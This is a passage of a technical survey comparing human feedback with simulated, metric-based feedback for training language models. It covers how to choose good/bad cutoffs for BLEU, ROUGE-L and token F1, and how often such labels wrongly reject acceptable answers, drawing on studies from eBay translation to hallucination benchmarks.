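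Kreutzer and colleagues then looked for what was wrong with the ratings. Three bilingual experts rated 1,000 of the translations again, and their averages did not correlate with the customers' (−0.05). Three other experts agreed with only 42.3% of a sample of 2,000 customer ratings, mostly the high ones. Customers gave one title for bean seeds a single star, while the experts gave it 4.66. Customers may have been rating the product, its picture or the whole purchase, and some may have been malicious. The experts hardly agreed with one another about the stars either, so part of the problem is that product titles, often just strings of keywords, are hard to rate.

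Half the titles had five stars, which also left little variation to learn from. A reward model's predictions correlated with BLEU at 0.88 on held-out data but with star ratings at only 0.12. BLEU depends entirely on the text, while the star ratings evidently depended in large part on other things.

The comparison somewhat favours the simulation, because BLEU was both the simulated reward and the final measure. The simulated log also contained different translations from the real one. Training on star ratings could have improved something BLEU does not measure, but the experts' checks make that unlikely. And when the predicted customer rating rose by 1.49 points, Kreutzer and colleagues found that the predictor was overrating translations with serious faults.

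Training on only the five-star translations raised BLEU to 34.35, but a random selection of the same size reached 34.16, and the whole log reached 34.47. The improvement came from training on eBay's own translations of product titles, regardless of their star ratings. A developer who looked only at the five-star result could wrongly attribute the improvement to customer feedback.

Shoppers' behaviour was more useful than their ratings. When someone searched in Spanish and clicked on a translated title, Kreutzer and colleagues rewarded the words in the title that matched the query. This is another overlap metric, but its reference is a query written by a user. The share of query words that appeared in the translations rose to 68.1%, compared with 63.2% for ordinary training on the same log. BLEU hardly changed, at 34.52 against 34.39. The researchers had to combine the reward with ordinary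 training, because the reward alone would have taught the network to output only the query.

### Human and simulated labels for a semantic parser

A semantic parser turns a question into a formal query that a database can run. In *Improving a Neural Semantic Parser by Counterfactual Learning from Human Bandit Feedback*, Lawrence and Riezler (2018) worked on questions about OpenStreetMap, such as how many hotels there are in Paris. Few people can write such queries, and checking that answer by hand would mean counting 951 hotels. Lawrence and Riezler therefore translated each query into simple statements, for instance that the town is Paris, and asked people to mark each statement right or wrong.

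Nine people checked 995 queries, taking 16.4 seconds per query on average. A query was labelled good if every statement was right. The individual statements also provided labels for parts of the query, so a mistake in one part did not give the other parts a bad label. For the simulation, a program compared 22,765 queries with the correct ones. It labelled a query good only if it was identical to the correct query, and a token good only if the correct query had the same token in the same position.

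The parser started with an F1 of 57.45. This F1 measures how many questions it answers correctly and is not token F1. The table shows the points gained.

| Training | People's labels, 995 queries | Simulated labels, 22,765 queries |
|---|---|---|
| Filtering: fully correct queries only | +0.34 | +5.77 |
| One yes-or-no label per query | +0.59 | +4.35 |
| Yes-or-no labels for each token | +0.66 | +6.40 |
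| The same, with reweighting across the log | +0.99 | +6.96 |

There were 23 times as many simulated labels, so the sevenfold difference in gains does not show that they are seven times as good. Lawrence and Riezler ran the simulation to find out whether their gains would grow with a larger log. They did not train on simulated labels for the same 995 queries, which would have separated the effect of the labels' quality from that of their number. Training on either kind of label mostly corrected the same type of mistake, the wrong map category, which accounted for 90% of the corrected queries with people's labels and 87% with simulated ones. For example, after training, the parser searched for a florist under "florist" instead of "retail".

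Two differences suggest that people's labels and the program's were not interchangeable. First, people marked 531 of the 995 queries (53%) fully correct, while the program accepted 46% of the larger set. All the queries came from the same parser, so people were probably more lenient, either because they missed errors or because they accepted queries that differed harmlessly from the stored one. The first thousand questions may also have been easier than the rest. Second, filtering clearly beat a single label per query in the simulation, but the two methods were too close to separate with people's labels, so a developer who chose a method by simulation might have chosen differently after asking people.

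The token labels have a systematic error of their own. If the parser leaves out one token near the start, every later token moves by one position, and the program marks most of them wrong even if they are right, a mistake that a person reading the statements would not make.

### Question answering in simulation and with people

Gao, Choi and Artzi (2022), in *Simulating Bandit Learning from User Feedback for Extractive Question Answering*, simulated feedback for a model that answers a question by selecting a span of words from a passage. The reward was 1 if the span began and ended exactly where the annotated answer did, and −0.1 otherwise. This test is stricter than ordinary exact match. If a passage names Jane Austen twice and the annotation marks the first mention, selecting the second counts as wrong.

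The model first trained on a few annotated examples and then learned from simulated feedback alone, one question at a time. The table gives token F1 before and after the feedback.

| Dataset | Starting from 64 examples | Starting from 1,024 examples |
|---|---|---|
| SQuAD | 18.0 → 81.6 | 78.0 → 85.2 |
| HotpotQA | 24.8 → 67.5 | 66.2 → 70.5 |
| Natural Questions | 21.8 → 61.8 | 61.8 → 67.9 |
| NewsQA | 20.6 → 1.1 | 55.1 → 56.3 |
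| TriviaQA | 16.2 → 17.5 | 34.2 → 62.1 |
| SearchQA | 34.4 → 3.1 | 65.0 → 70.3 |

On the first three datasets, feedback greatly improved even a very weak model, but on the others it could make one far worse. Gao and colleagues suspect the annotations were the cause. Programs had matched the questions in TriviaQA and SearchQA to web passages, and people score only 69.4 F1 on NewsQA. A stronger starting model avoided the problem with the same labels, but only if it was trained as the feedback came in. When the researchers collected all the feedback before training, even models that started from 1,024 examples fell below 8 F1 on TriviaQA and SearchQA.

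Gao and colleagues also flipped labels at random. When learning worked without flips, flipping 8% of the labels did little harm, and flipping 20% was usually tolerable, although it could ruin a model that started from 64 examples. As with BLEU, robustness to random errors didn't guarantee robustness to bad references. They acknowledge that real noise is likely to be more systematic than random flips.

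Using token F1 as a continuous reward gave no clear improvement over the yes-or-no label. In one sample, about 85% of the F1 scores were already 0 or 1, so the two rewards were nearly the same. This also helps explain why distorting F1 with the formulas of Nguyen and colleagues had a negligible effect. Rounding and skewing leave 0 and 1 unchanged, and the noise almost disappears at the ends of the scale. Neither finding should carry over to long answers, whose scores mostly fall between 0 and 1.

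A year later, a team including the same three researchers collected ratings from people instead of simulating them. In *Continually Improving Extractive QA via Human Feedback* (Gao, Chen and colleagues, 2023), crowdworkers asked questions about Wikipedia topics without seeing the passage, read the model's answer in its context, and marked it correct, partially correct or wrong. The model started from 512 annotated examples and trained after every 200 or so interactions. Over nine rounds and 1,831 interactions, its token F1 on separate test questions rose from 39 to 67, and the share of answers marked correct rose from 48% to 69%.

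To check whether people had learned to ask easier questions, the researchers brought back the original model in the ninth round and assigned questions to the old and new models at random. People marked 47.9% of the old model's answers correct, almost the same share as in the first round, so easier questions did not explain the improvement.

Learning from people worked, even though 18% of the feedback in a sample of 100 interactions was wrong. But the model improved mostly on questions with no answer in the passage, which made up 35–40% of the questions people asked and none of the simulated ones. At first the model classified only 5.5% of questions as unanswerable. Its F1 rose from 12.5 to 74.1 on the unanswerable questions and from 55.4 to 62 on the answerable ones. Given the mix of questions, the unanswerable ones account for roughly five-sixths of the total gain.

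The best training schedule may also differ between simulated and human feedback. In the simulation, collecting all the feedback before training often worked better than learning continuously, at least on the cleaner datasets and with stronger starting models. With human feedback, four rounds of about 200 interactions each gave an F1 of 64.3, while a single round of about 800 gave 56.6, mainly because the single-round model still labeled too few questions unanswerable. The training procedures differed, so the results don't directly contradict each other, but the simulation could not have revealed the problem with unanswerable questions.

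### Where people and references disagree

A simulated rating depends only on the output and the reference. Someone who asks who wrote *Pride and Prejudice* has no reference and usually doesn't know the answer. That person would accept a full sentence naming Jane Austen, but might also believe "Charlotte Brontë". Exact match rejects both answers. Human errors of this kind favour plausible answers, so they would not average out as random errors would. In 2023, Gao and colleagues made these errors less likely by showing each answer in its passage, but many chatbot users have no passage to check.

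Users also choose whether to give a rating. The simulations produced a rating for every output, and the crowdworkers in the 2023 study were paid to respond. Gao and colleagues note that real users may rarely leave feedback or may leave it carelessly, and that some might try to sabotage the system. If annoyed users respond more often than satisfied ones, the labels will overstate how often answers are bad, even if every rating is honest.

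Simulating users' comparisons requires an assumption about how small a difference they would notice. In *Multi-Source Test-Time Adaptation as Dueling Bandits for Extractive Question Answering*, Ye, Xie and Ng (2023) simulated yes-or-no labels and pairwise comparisons for choosing among several question-answering models. An answer received a "yes" only if its position exactly matched that of the annotated span. In comparisons, a program chose the answer with the higher F1, computed over word positions, and recorded no preference only when the scores were equal. One wrong answer could therefore beat another because it overlapped the annotated span by a single word, even though a person might see no reason to prefer either.

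Training with comparisons worked better across six datasets, but this doesn't settle which form of feedback is better, because the comparison method also trained both models on the preferred answer, while the yes-or-no method trained one model at a time.

Success in simulation shows that a training method can improve a known metric when given only one score per output or one preference per pair, which is worth knowing before paying for ratings. It does not show whether users would reward the same changes. Testing that would require having people and a metric rate the same outputs, training a model on each set of ratings, and having people judge both models. The eBay and OpenStreetMap studies came closest, but neither asked people to judge the trained models. The eBay study also used different translations for the two kinds of reward, and the OpenStreetMap study used far more simulated labels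 than human ones.

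## Choosing the cutoff between good and bad

Only yes-or-no labels need a cutoff. A developer who can't pay people to rate every answer can often pay them to rate a few hundred, which is enough to choose a cutoff by measurement rather than copy one from an earlier paper.

### Sweeping the cutoff

People first judge each answer in the sample acceptable or unacceptable, without seeing its score. A program then scores the answers and tries different cutoffs. A label changes only when the cutoff passes an observed score, so a sample of *n* answers has at most *n* + 1 cutoffs worth trying. For each cutoff τ, the program computes the rate of wrongly rejected answers, R(τ), and the rate of wrongly accepted answers, A(τ). Raising the cutoff trades one for the other, so the developer has to decide how bad each error is. If a wrong rejection costs c_R and a wrong acceptance costs c_A, the best cutoff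 is the one with the lowest total:

cost = c_R × wrongly rejected answers + c_A × wrongly accepted answers

Suppose people have judged 60 of 100 answers acceptable and the other 40 unacceptable. The table shows invented results for a range of cutoffs, with three ways of weighing the errors.

| Cutoff | Wrongly rejected | Wrongly accepted | Cost if errors are equally bad | Cost if acceptances are three times as bad | Cost if rejections are three times as bad |
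|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 6 of 60 | 26 of 40 | 32 | 84 | **44** |
| 0.3 | 18 of 60 | 12 of 40 | **30** | 54 | 66 |
| 0.5 | 33 of 60 | 4 of 40 | 37 | **45** | 103 |
| 0.7 | 45 of 60 | 2 of 40 | 47 | 51 | 137 |

How much weight to give each kind of labeling error depends on the training method. Filtering calls for a high cutoff as long as enough answers remain. Labeling a good answer as bad does more harm under KTO and policy gradients with a reward of −1, because these methods make the model less likely to produce that answer.

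The mix of answers matters too. If the training data contains a different share of acceptable answers from the sample, the developer should minimise

c_R × α × R(τ) + c_A × (1 − α) × A(τ)

where α is the share of acceptable answers in the training data. With equal costs, the best cutoff in the table is 0.3. If only 10% of the training answers are acceptable, it becomes 0.7, because there are now far more bad answers to let through.

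Researchers often choose a cutoff without considering how much harm each kind of error does. In *On the Effectiveness of Automated Metrics for Text Generation Systems*, von Däniken, Deriu and colleagues (2022) try every observed score and keep the one at which the two error rates are closest to equal. In the example, that rule picks 0.3 regardless of the harm. The rule is reasonable for their purpose, describing a metric with a single number, but a developer making training labels has no particular reason to want equal error rates.

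### Error rates depend on who wrote the answers

Von Däniken and colleagues built their framework to find out how much yes-or-no labels reveal about a system. One of their two test cases was English-to-German news translation, with seven systems from a 2021 competition. Experts had marked the errors in 527 translations by each system, and a translation counted as acceptable only if it had none.

The best metric, a neural one called BLEURT, labelled about 60% of the acceptable translations good and about 60% of the unacceptable ones bad. For BLEU, both figures were about 52%, compared with 50% for random guessing. The standard for an acceptable translation was strict, and a single small error may barely change a BLEU score, so BLEU might do better at separating decent translations from terrible ones.

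If α is the true share of acceptable outputs, the share *p* that the metric labels good is

p = α × (1 − R) + (1 − α) × A

Solving for α gives an estimate of the system's true quality:

α = (p − A) / (1 − R − A)

The denominator measures how informative the labels are. It is 1 for perfect labels and 0 for a coin toss. With BLEURT's error rates it is 0.2, so if a system improves by ten percentage points, the share of outputs labelled good rises by two. With BLEU's error rates it is 0.04, and the same improvement raises the share by 0.4 points. A developer who tracks training by the share of good labels could easily miss a rise that small.

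The formula needs the correct R and A for the system being evaluated. Von Däniken and colleagues plotted the trade-off between BLEURT's two error rates for three translation systems and got a different curve for each, so they estimated the rates separately for each system. They recommend measuring the rates again for each new domain. Their theory assumes that the rates do not depend on the system, which they acknowledge as a limitation.

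This is awkward for training, because a model's answers change as it learns. A cutoff chosen on the starting model's answers may have different error rates a thousand steps later, especially if the model has learned to write shorter answers or to copy the style of the references. Their study did not involve training, so it doesn't show how fast the error rates would change. The obvious precaution is to have people judge a fresh sample of answers from time to time.

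A small sample also leaves the error rates uncertain. If the metric accepted *m* of *n* unacceptable answers, and every value of A seemed equally likely beforehand, then A follows the distribution

A ~ Beta(m + 1, n − m + 1)

If the metric accepts 10 of 40 unacceptable answers, the observed rate is 25%, but the 95% interval runs from about 14% to 40%. If a good model gives only 10 unacceptable answers in a sample of 100 and the metric accepts 2 of them, the interval runs from about 6% to just over 50%. Von Däniken and colleagues warn of this problem for systems that are right more than 90% or less than 10% of the time. Judging more answers of the rarer kind narrows the interval.

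Scoring more outputs automatically does not help with this. In the translation case, they calculate that they could not have told the systems apart even with a billion more BLEU scores per system, because the 527 human judgements left BLEU's error rates too uncertain.

### ROUGE-L on 900 answers

Published cutoffs for ROUGE-L are mostly 0.3 or 0.5. *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks* (Valjakka, Mylläri and colleagues, 2026) lists four earlier papers that use ROUGE-L to decide whether an answer is correct. One requires a score above 0.3. The other three use 0.5, though one of them also tries 0.3. All four use the resulting labels to test hallucination detectors, not to train the model that answers.

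Valjakka and colleagues compared such labels with human judgement. They took 300 questions from three collections: TriviaQA (general knowledge), HotpotQA (questions that combine several facts) and TruthfulQA (questions that invite common misconceptions). Three small models from 2024 answered each question, giving 900 answers. One annotator judged all of them and a second judged 300.

An answer counted as hallucinated if it contradicted the reference or contained a specific false claim, even alongside the right answer. "Paris, founded in 1887" is therefore hallucinated. Any answer that isn't hallucinated is called "acceptable" below, including "I am not sure." A developer who wants useful answers would probably count that answer as unacceptable, and would get somewhat different error rates from the same scores.

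The researchers tried every cutoff from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.01 and kept the one with the highest Cohen's kappa. Kappa measures how well two sets of labels agree beyond what chance would produce:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

The agreement statistic κ is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. For Llama-3-8B, the labels from ROUGE-L matched the annotator's on 71.7% of the answers. Two sets of labels with the same proportions of good and bad would match on 52.5% by chance, so κ = (0.717 − 0.525) / (1 − 0.525) = 0.40.

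A "positive" in the study is a hallucination, so a false positive is an answer wrongly rejected and a false negative is one wrongly accepted. The rates below are calculated from the study's error counts and the share of each model's answers that the annotator judged to be hallucinations.

| Answering model | Best cutoff | Wrongly rejected | Wrongly accepted | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 0.06 | 15 of 166 (9%) | 70 of 134 (52%) | 0.40 |
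| Gemma-2-9B | 0.07 | 27 of 186 (15%) | 44 of 114 (39%) | 0.48 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.03 | 6 of 147 (4%) | 83 of 153 (54%) | 0.41 |

The labels are poor even with the best cutoffs, which are about a tenth of the usual ones. For two of the three models, ROUGE-L labels more than half of the unacceptable answers as good. The two annotators agreed with each other much better, with a kappa of 0.81.

These cutoffs would make a weak filter. Of the 221 Llama answers that ROUGE-L labels good, 151 (68%) are acceptable, compared with 55% of all Llama answers. Filtering raises the acceptable share from 62% to 78% for Gemma and from 49% to 63% for Mistral. If a developer fine-tuned on the accepted answers, 22% to 37% of them would still contain a false claim, depending on the model.

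The figures in the table look slightly better than they should, because the researchers chose each cutoff on the same answers they tested it on. When they chose cutoffs on two-thirds of the answers and tested them on the remaining third, kappa fell to between 0.35 and 0.47, and the cutoffs stayed between 0.03 and 0.10. The cutoffs are therefore fairly stable, and more careful tuning would not have made the labels reliable.

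Valjakka and colleagues do not report ROUGE-L's error rates at the usual cutoffs of 0.3 and 0.5. Kappa can't be higher at those cutoffs than in the table, and there can't be fewer wrong rejections. There are probably far more, because the answers were long. Among 140 answers that both annotators found free of hallucinations, the median length was 51 words. A 51-word answer that contains a two-word reference has a ROUGE-L of 2 × 2 / (51 + 2), or 0.075. That would just pass the best cutoff for each of the three models, but it is far below 0.3 and 0.5.

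The low cutoffs also explain the wrong acceptances. With a two-word reference and a cutoff of 0.03, a 60-word answer passes if it shares one word with the reference. At a cutoff this low, the ROUGE-L label mostly records whether the two texts share any words, not how similar they are.

Two metrics with similar kappas can make different kinds of errors, which matters for training. On Gemma's answers, BERTScore at its best cutoff had a kappa of 0.49, almost the same as ROUGE-L's 0.48. But BERTScore wrongly rejected 30% of the acceptable answers and wrongly accepted 18% of the others, while ROUGE-L wrongly rejected 15% and wrongly accepted 39%. BERTScore would be better for filtering out bad answers here, and ROUGE-L would be better for someone who mainly wants to avoid punishing correct ones.

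A judge model did much better than either. When the researchers asked GPT-5-mini whether Llama's answers contained factual errors, it wrongly rejected 15 of them, as many as ROUGE-L, but wrongly accepted only 21, compared with ROUGE-L's 70. But when the prompt treated anything missing from the reference as a hallucination, the same model wrongly rejected 70 answers and wrongly accepted 3. People who label a sample for choosing a cutoff also need clear instructions, since they could otherwise count a correct detail as an error because the reference omits it.

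Some of the disagreement comes from truncated answers. The researchers limited answer length, which cut off 258 of the 900 answers. With cutoffs chosen on separate answers, ROUGE-L's kappa was 0.45 on complete answers and 0.25 on truncated ones. Agreement between the two human annotators fell less, from 0.83 to 0.75. Even on complete answers, ROUGE-L was much less reliable than a second annotator.

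### References of different lengths

One cutoff has to serve every prompt, but the same score means different things when the references differ in length. Suppose an answer of *a* words contains all *r* words of the reference in order. Its ROUGE-L, like its token F1, is 2r / (a + r), so it passes a cutoff τ only if

a ≤ r × (2 − τ) / τ

The longest answer that can pass is therefore proportional to the length of the reference.

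| Length of reference | Longest passing answer at cutoff 0.5 | At cutoff 0.3 | At cutoff 0.06 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 word | 3 words | 5 words | 32 words |
| 2 words | 6 words | 11 words | 64 words |
| 10 words | 30 words | 56 words | 323 words |

A cutoff of 0.3 allows an answer as long as a paragraph if the reference is a sentence, but not even a full sentence if the reference is a name. Valjakka and colleagues' data contains both kinds of reference. For the question of which city the River Yarra flows through, the reference is "Melbourne", and a model's correct 19-word sentence scores 2 / 20 = 0.10. For the question of who led the Israelites after the death of Moses, the reference is "Joshua". A correct 62-word answer scores 2 / 63, or about 0.03, so it would pass the best cutoff for Mistral but fail the best cutoff for Llama.

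Long references often repeat the question, so a wrong answer can score high by matching the repeated words. For a question about a magazine, one reference is "Security Management is the monthly magazine of ASIS International". If a model answers "Security Technology is the monthly magazine of ASIS International", eight of the nine words match, and the wrong answer scores 0.89, far above the right answer about Melbourne. If the reference had been only "Security Management", the same wrong answer would have scored 0.18. Any single cutoff low enough to accept the Melbourne answer also accepts the wrong magazine.

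BLEU is even harder to use with short references. A two-word reference contains no sequence of three or four words, so without smoothing, BLEU is zero for every answer, including a perfect one. Any cutoff above zero then rejects them all. With smoothing, the score of a short answer depends largely on how large a correction the smoothing adds.

A developer can group the prompts by the length of their references and choose a separate cutoff for each group. This should help with the problem in the table, but each group needs its own sample of human judgements, and the error rates become less certain as the samples shrink. Separate cutoffs for these groups also don't account for differences in answer length. The best cutoff for Mistral was lower than for the other two models on the same questions, which Valjakka and colleagues link to Mistral's longer answers.

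### BLEU cutoffs in ShadowBench

Han, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *SHADOWBENCH*, tried a range of BLEU cutoffs on a very different task. Their benchmark has 178 advanced mathematical theorems, which AI systems must translate from ordinary language into code for Lean, a program that checks proofs. Lean can confirm that a proof is valid, but not that the system has stated the right theorem. Two mathematicians therefore judged whether each output that Lean accepted had the intended meaning. The researchers compared the mathematicians' verdicts with several automatic metrics, including a yes-or-no label based on the output's BLEU score against a reference in Lean.

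They looked for the cutoff with the best F1, the harmonic mean of the labels' precision (the share of answers labelled good that are acceptable) and recall (the share of acceptable answers labelled good). This F1 is not the same as token F1. They did this for two coding agents, Claude Code and Codex, both with extra tools for working in Lean. F1 peaked at 0.436 for Claude Code, with a cutoff of 0.05, and at 0.427 for Codex, with a cutoff of 0.1. Labelling every output good would have given 0.353 and 0.322, so choosing the best cutoff raised F1 by only about 0.1.

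Han and colleagues chose a cutoff of 0.1, which had the best average F1 over the two agents. This lowered Claude Code's F1 from 0.436 to 0.388. The counts below follow from the rates they report at that cutoff. "All six" covers the two agents and Claude Code running a different model, each with and without the extra tools.

| System | Wrongly rejected | Wrongly accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code with tools | 5 of 18 (28%) | 36 of 66 (55%) |
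| Codex with tools | 3 of 19 (16%) | 40 of 80 (50%) |
| Codex without tools | 4 of 4 | 9 of 26 (35%) |
| All six | 14 of 43 (33%) | 95 of 199 (48%) |

The label was right for 55% of all outputs. Because few outputs were acceptable, only 29 of the 124 that BLEU labelled good had the intended meaning. The researchers had tuned this cutoff on some of the same outputs, so it was close to the most favourable one for BLEU.

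The error rates again seem to depend on the system, although some of the differences may be chance because so few outputs were acceptable. Even modest differences matter when the labels carry little information. BLEU labelled 56 of Codex's 99 outputs good. A developer who measured the error rates on Claude Code and put them into von Däniken and colleagues' formula would estimate that 11% of Codex's outputs were acceptable, whereas the mathematicians accepted 19%.

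BLEU looked much better at comparing whole systems. When Han and colleagues ranked the six systems by average BLEU over all 178 problems, the ranking correlated at 0.90 with the mathematicians' ranking. That is a fairly easy test, because the systems differed greatly in how often Lean accepted their output at all. A developer could wrongly conclude from such a correlation that BLEU was accurate enough to label individual outputs.

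The researchers also tried the metrics on ProofNet, an older collection of undergraduate problems whose reference statements are about a third shorter. They do not give the BLEU cutoff again, but it was presumably still 0.1. The mathematicians judged a set of outputs from a small Llama model and found 80% acceptable. BLEU labelled all of them good, including the 20% with the wrong meaning, whereas on the other collection it had rejected a third of the acceptable outputs. The shorter references may have contributed to this difference, since a short theorem can be stated in fewer ways, but the model and the problems were different too.

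## How often acceptable answers are labelled bad

Published estimates of how often overlap labels reject acceptable answers range from about 7% to more than 80%. Much of that variation comes from answer style. A correct answer usually matches the reference if the system copies a few words from a passage, but usually doesn't if a chat model replies in sentences. Nearly all the evidence concerns yes-or-no labels, and most of it comes from grading finished systems rather than training them.

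### Causes of wrong rejection

An acceptable answer can miss the reference in several ways.

| Cause | Question | Reference | Acceptable answer | Token F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paraphrase | What is one element a topographic map shows? | relief | elevation | 0 |
| Alias | Who is the chief executive of Apple? | Timothy Donald Cook | Tim Cook | 0.4 |
| Extra true detail | When was *Pride and Prejudice* written? | 1813 | Pride and Prejudice was written by Jane Austen and published in 1813 | 0.15 |
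| Different precision | When did the US flag get its 50th star? | July 4, 1960 | 1960 | 0.5 |
| Different format | How much will sea levels rise from 1990 to 2100? | 50–140 cm | 0.5–1.4 m | 0 |
| Incomplete reference | What was Beijing previously known as? | Peking | Jicheng | 0 |

Exact match labels all six answers bad. A token-F1 cutoff of 0.5 labels only the date good, and a cutoff of 0.3 also labels Tim Cook good. The Apple example comes from *What's in a Name?* (Si, Zhao and Boyd-Graber, 2021), the sea-level example from *Tomayto, Tomahto. Beyond Token-level Answer Equivalence for Question Answering Evaluation* (Bulian, Buck and colleagues, 2022), and the map and novel examples from *The Illusion of Progress* (Janiak, Binkowski and colleagues, 2025).

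The other two examples are from *Evaluating Open-Domain Question Answering in the Era of Large Language Models* (Kamalloo, Dziri and colleagues, 2023), which measured how common each cause is. The researchers took 301 questions from Natural Questions, a collection of real Google searches, and gathered 1,490 different answers from 12 systems. Two of the researchers judged every answer, using a search engine and without knowing which system had written it. They disagreed on 202 answers (13.6%), and a third person settled those.

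People accepted 493 answers that matched no reference. About half (50.3%) had the same meaning as a reference but used different words. That group includes aliases (9.3% of the 493), answers that add or drop a word or two, such as "citizens" for "ordinary citizens" (11.4%), and explanations that contain the reference (10.1%). Another 15.0% gave a date or place at a different level of precision.

The rest had more to do with the questions and references than with how the texts were compared. Questions that ask for a list, an example or several facts at once accounted for 20.6% of the 493, often because the references covered only some of the right answers. In a further 14%, the question was ambiguous or the reference was wrong. For example, the reference gave the largest ethnic group in Mexico as "K'iche'" when the right answer was "Mestizos". Better text comparison can't do much about a missing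 or wrong reference. When Kamalloo and colleagues gave GPT-4 the question, the reference and the answer, it still rejected 137 of the 493, mostly in these two groups.

### Wrong answers with high overlap

The opposite error happens when a wrong answer contains most of the reference's words. If the reference is "The vaccine is effective in older adults", the answer "The vaccine is not effective in older adults" has a token F1 and a ROUGE-L of 0.92. "It works well in people over 65" means much the same as the reference but shares only the word "in" with it and scores 0.15, so any cutoff that accepts this paraphrase also accepts the negation.

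Changing a name or number has a similar effect. One *SQuAD* question asks what people commonly believe about the relationship between NP and co-NP, two classes of computational problems. The reference is "NP is not equal to co-NP". A system answered "P is not equal to NP", which is a different claim even though five of its six words match the reference. Bulian and colleagues also give an example where one missing word makes an answer wrong. Asked what is typical of the weather in Southern California besides sunshine, a system answered "rain". The reference was "infrequent rain", so the answer scored 0.67.

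Kané and colleagues tested whether overlap scores could rank sentences by their logical relation to a given sentence, from contradictory to unrelated to implied. On 300 examples, the correlation with the correct order was 0.26 for ROUGE, 0.22 for BLEU and 0.74 for a neural similarity model. The paper's text and table captions conflict on which results belong to this test, and if the captions are wrong, the figures are 0.53, 0.47 and 0.72 respectively. The test did not apply a cutoff to the scores.

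### Exact match against human judgement

The main studies of answer equivalence date from 2021 to 2023 and tested systems that today's models have long surpassed. Bulian and colleagues collected 23,260 ratings of *SQuAD* answers that did not exactly match the reference. Raters saw the question, the passage, the reference and the answer. They accepted an answer if it gave at least as much relevant information as the reference, with nothing misleading or superfluous.

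The raters accepted 55% of these non-matching answers. (The figure appears to be a share of individual ratings, so an answer with several ratings counts several times.) The share of all acceptable answers that exact match wrongly rejects can be much lower, because its denominator includes the acceptable answers that match a reference. For example, exact match rejected 1,205 answers from XLNet, a strong system at the time, and people accepted 66% of those. But most of XLNet's answers matched a reference, so exact match wrongly rejected only about 8% of the system's acceptable answers.

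The next table shows how often exact match rejected acceptable answers from several systems, calculated from each system's accuracy under exact match and under human judgement. The two accuracy columns are percentages of all questions, and the last column is a percentage of acceptable answers. In both studies, every exact match counted as acceptable.

| System | Questions | Exact match accepts | People accept | Wrongly rejected |
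|---|---|---|---|---|
| Luke | SQuAD | 89.8% | 96.8% | 7% |
| XLNet | SQuAD | 88.6% | 96.7% | 8% |
| BiDAF | SQuAD | 71.6% | 83.3% | 14% |
| DPR | Natural Questions | 45.9% | 58.8% | 22% |
| R2-D2 | Natural Questions | 52.8% | 71.4% | 26% |
| InstructGPT, 64 examples in the prompt | Natural Questions | 33.9% | 75.8% | 55% |
| InstructGPT, no examples | Natural Questions | 12.6% | 71.4% | 82% |

The three *SQuAD* systems copied their answers from a passage that contained the reference, and each question had up to six references, so the low rates are unsurprising. Comparing R2-D2 with InstructGPT is more informative because the questions and references were the same. Without examples, InstructGPT gave acceptable answers to 215 of the 301 questions, as many as R2-D2. Exact match accepted 159 of R2-D2's answers and 38 of InstructGPT's. Showing InstructGPT 64 questions with short answers reduced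 the share of its acceptable answers labelled bad from 82% to 55%, which suggests that much of the problem was the form of its answers.

Such uneven errors also distort comparisons between systems. Across the 12 systems that Kamalloo and colleagues tested, the ranking by human judgement had a correlation of only 0.23 with the ranking by exact match and 0.37 with the ranking by average F1.

Partial credit helps with short answers if the cutoff is low. Bulian and colleagues' test set contains only answers that exact match would reject. Token F1 with a cutoff of 0.5 agreed with 76% of the ratings in that set. A cutoff of 0.2, which worked best on separate training data, raised agreement to about 83%, so most of the answers that scored between 0.2 and 0.5 must have been acceptable.

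Extra references also raised XLNet's average token F1, used as a continuous score, from 86.6 with one reference per question to 94.2 with all available references (three per question on average). Human judges marked 96.7% of its answers correct.

Aliases alone explain fewer of the rejections. Si and colleagues added alternative names from Wikipedia and from Freebase, a database of facts, to the references in three collections. On TriviaQA, the share of questions with an exact match rose from 49.9% to 54.7%, so the original references had rejected about 9% of the answers that the longer lists accept. On Natural Questions and SQuAD the figure was about 4%. These figures probably underestimate the total rate, because the longer lists still reject paraphrases and answers with extra detail. When the researchers checked 50 newly accepted answers from each collection, they judged 50, 48 and 47 correct.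 But an alias can be wrong for a particular question. Freebase lists "Everton F.C." as an alias for "the people's club", which is wrong when the question asks for the football club's nickname.

Checking only whether an answer contains a reference answer still misses aliases and paraphrases. Wang and colleagues compared this check with human judgement for five systems. For the most accurate system, people accepted 80.3% of the answers to Natural Questions, but only 61.8% passed the check. The check therefore rejected at least 23% of the acceptable answers, and more if any that passed were unacceptable. On TriviaQA, people accepted 86.8% and 82.1% passed, so at least 5% of the acceptable answers were rejected. TriviaQA's long lists of aliases may explain part of the difference.

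### ROUGE-L with a cutoff of 0.3

Janiak and colleagues compared ROUGE-L with human judgement on 200 of Mistral-7B's answers to questions from Natural Questions. An answer was labelled good if its ROUGE-L score was at least 0.3. Three annotators judged each answer correct, incorrect or a refusal, and refusals counted as incorrect. The study reports that ROUGE-L had a precision of 0.401, a recall of 0.957 and an agreement with the annotators (Cohen's kappa) of 0.142. GPT-4o mini, used as a judge model, had the same recall, a precision of 0.736 and a kappa of 0.723.

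A positive here is a hallucination, meaning an answer labelled bad. Precision is therefore the share of answers labelled bad that really were unacceptable, and recall is the share of unacceptable answers labelled bad. The reported figures fit these counts:

| People's verdict | ROUGE-L: good | ROUGE-L: bad | Judge model: good | Judge model: bad |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 130 acceptable answers | 30 | 100 | 106 | 24 |
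| 70 unacceptable answers | 3 | 67 | 3 | 67 |

ROUGE-L wrongly rejected 100 of the 130 acceptable answers (77%) and wrongly accepted 3 of the 70 unacceptable ones (4%). The judge model also wrongly accepted 3 unacceptable answers, but it wrongly rejected only 24 acceptable ones (18%).

*The Illusion of Progress* contradicts itself about this result. Its abstract describes high recall and very low precision, which fits the reported figures. But in the August 2025 version, the discussion says ROUGE has high precision but misses many hallucinations. The published version, from November, corrects one passage with this error and leaves another. An appendix also calls a correct answer marked incorrect a "false negative", although it would be a false positive under the definition used for the reported precision and recall.

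The 77% applies to this sample, not to Mistral's answers in general. The researchers wanted to study ROUGE's failures, so they chose the sample to include cases where ROUGE-L and the judge model disagreed. Since the judge is usually right, such a sample makes ROUGE-L look worse than it is. The two must have agreed on at least 58 answers, since ROUGE-L labelled 167 bad and the judge 91, although the appendix reads as if they disagreed on every one.

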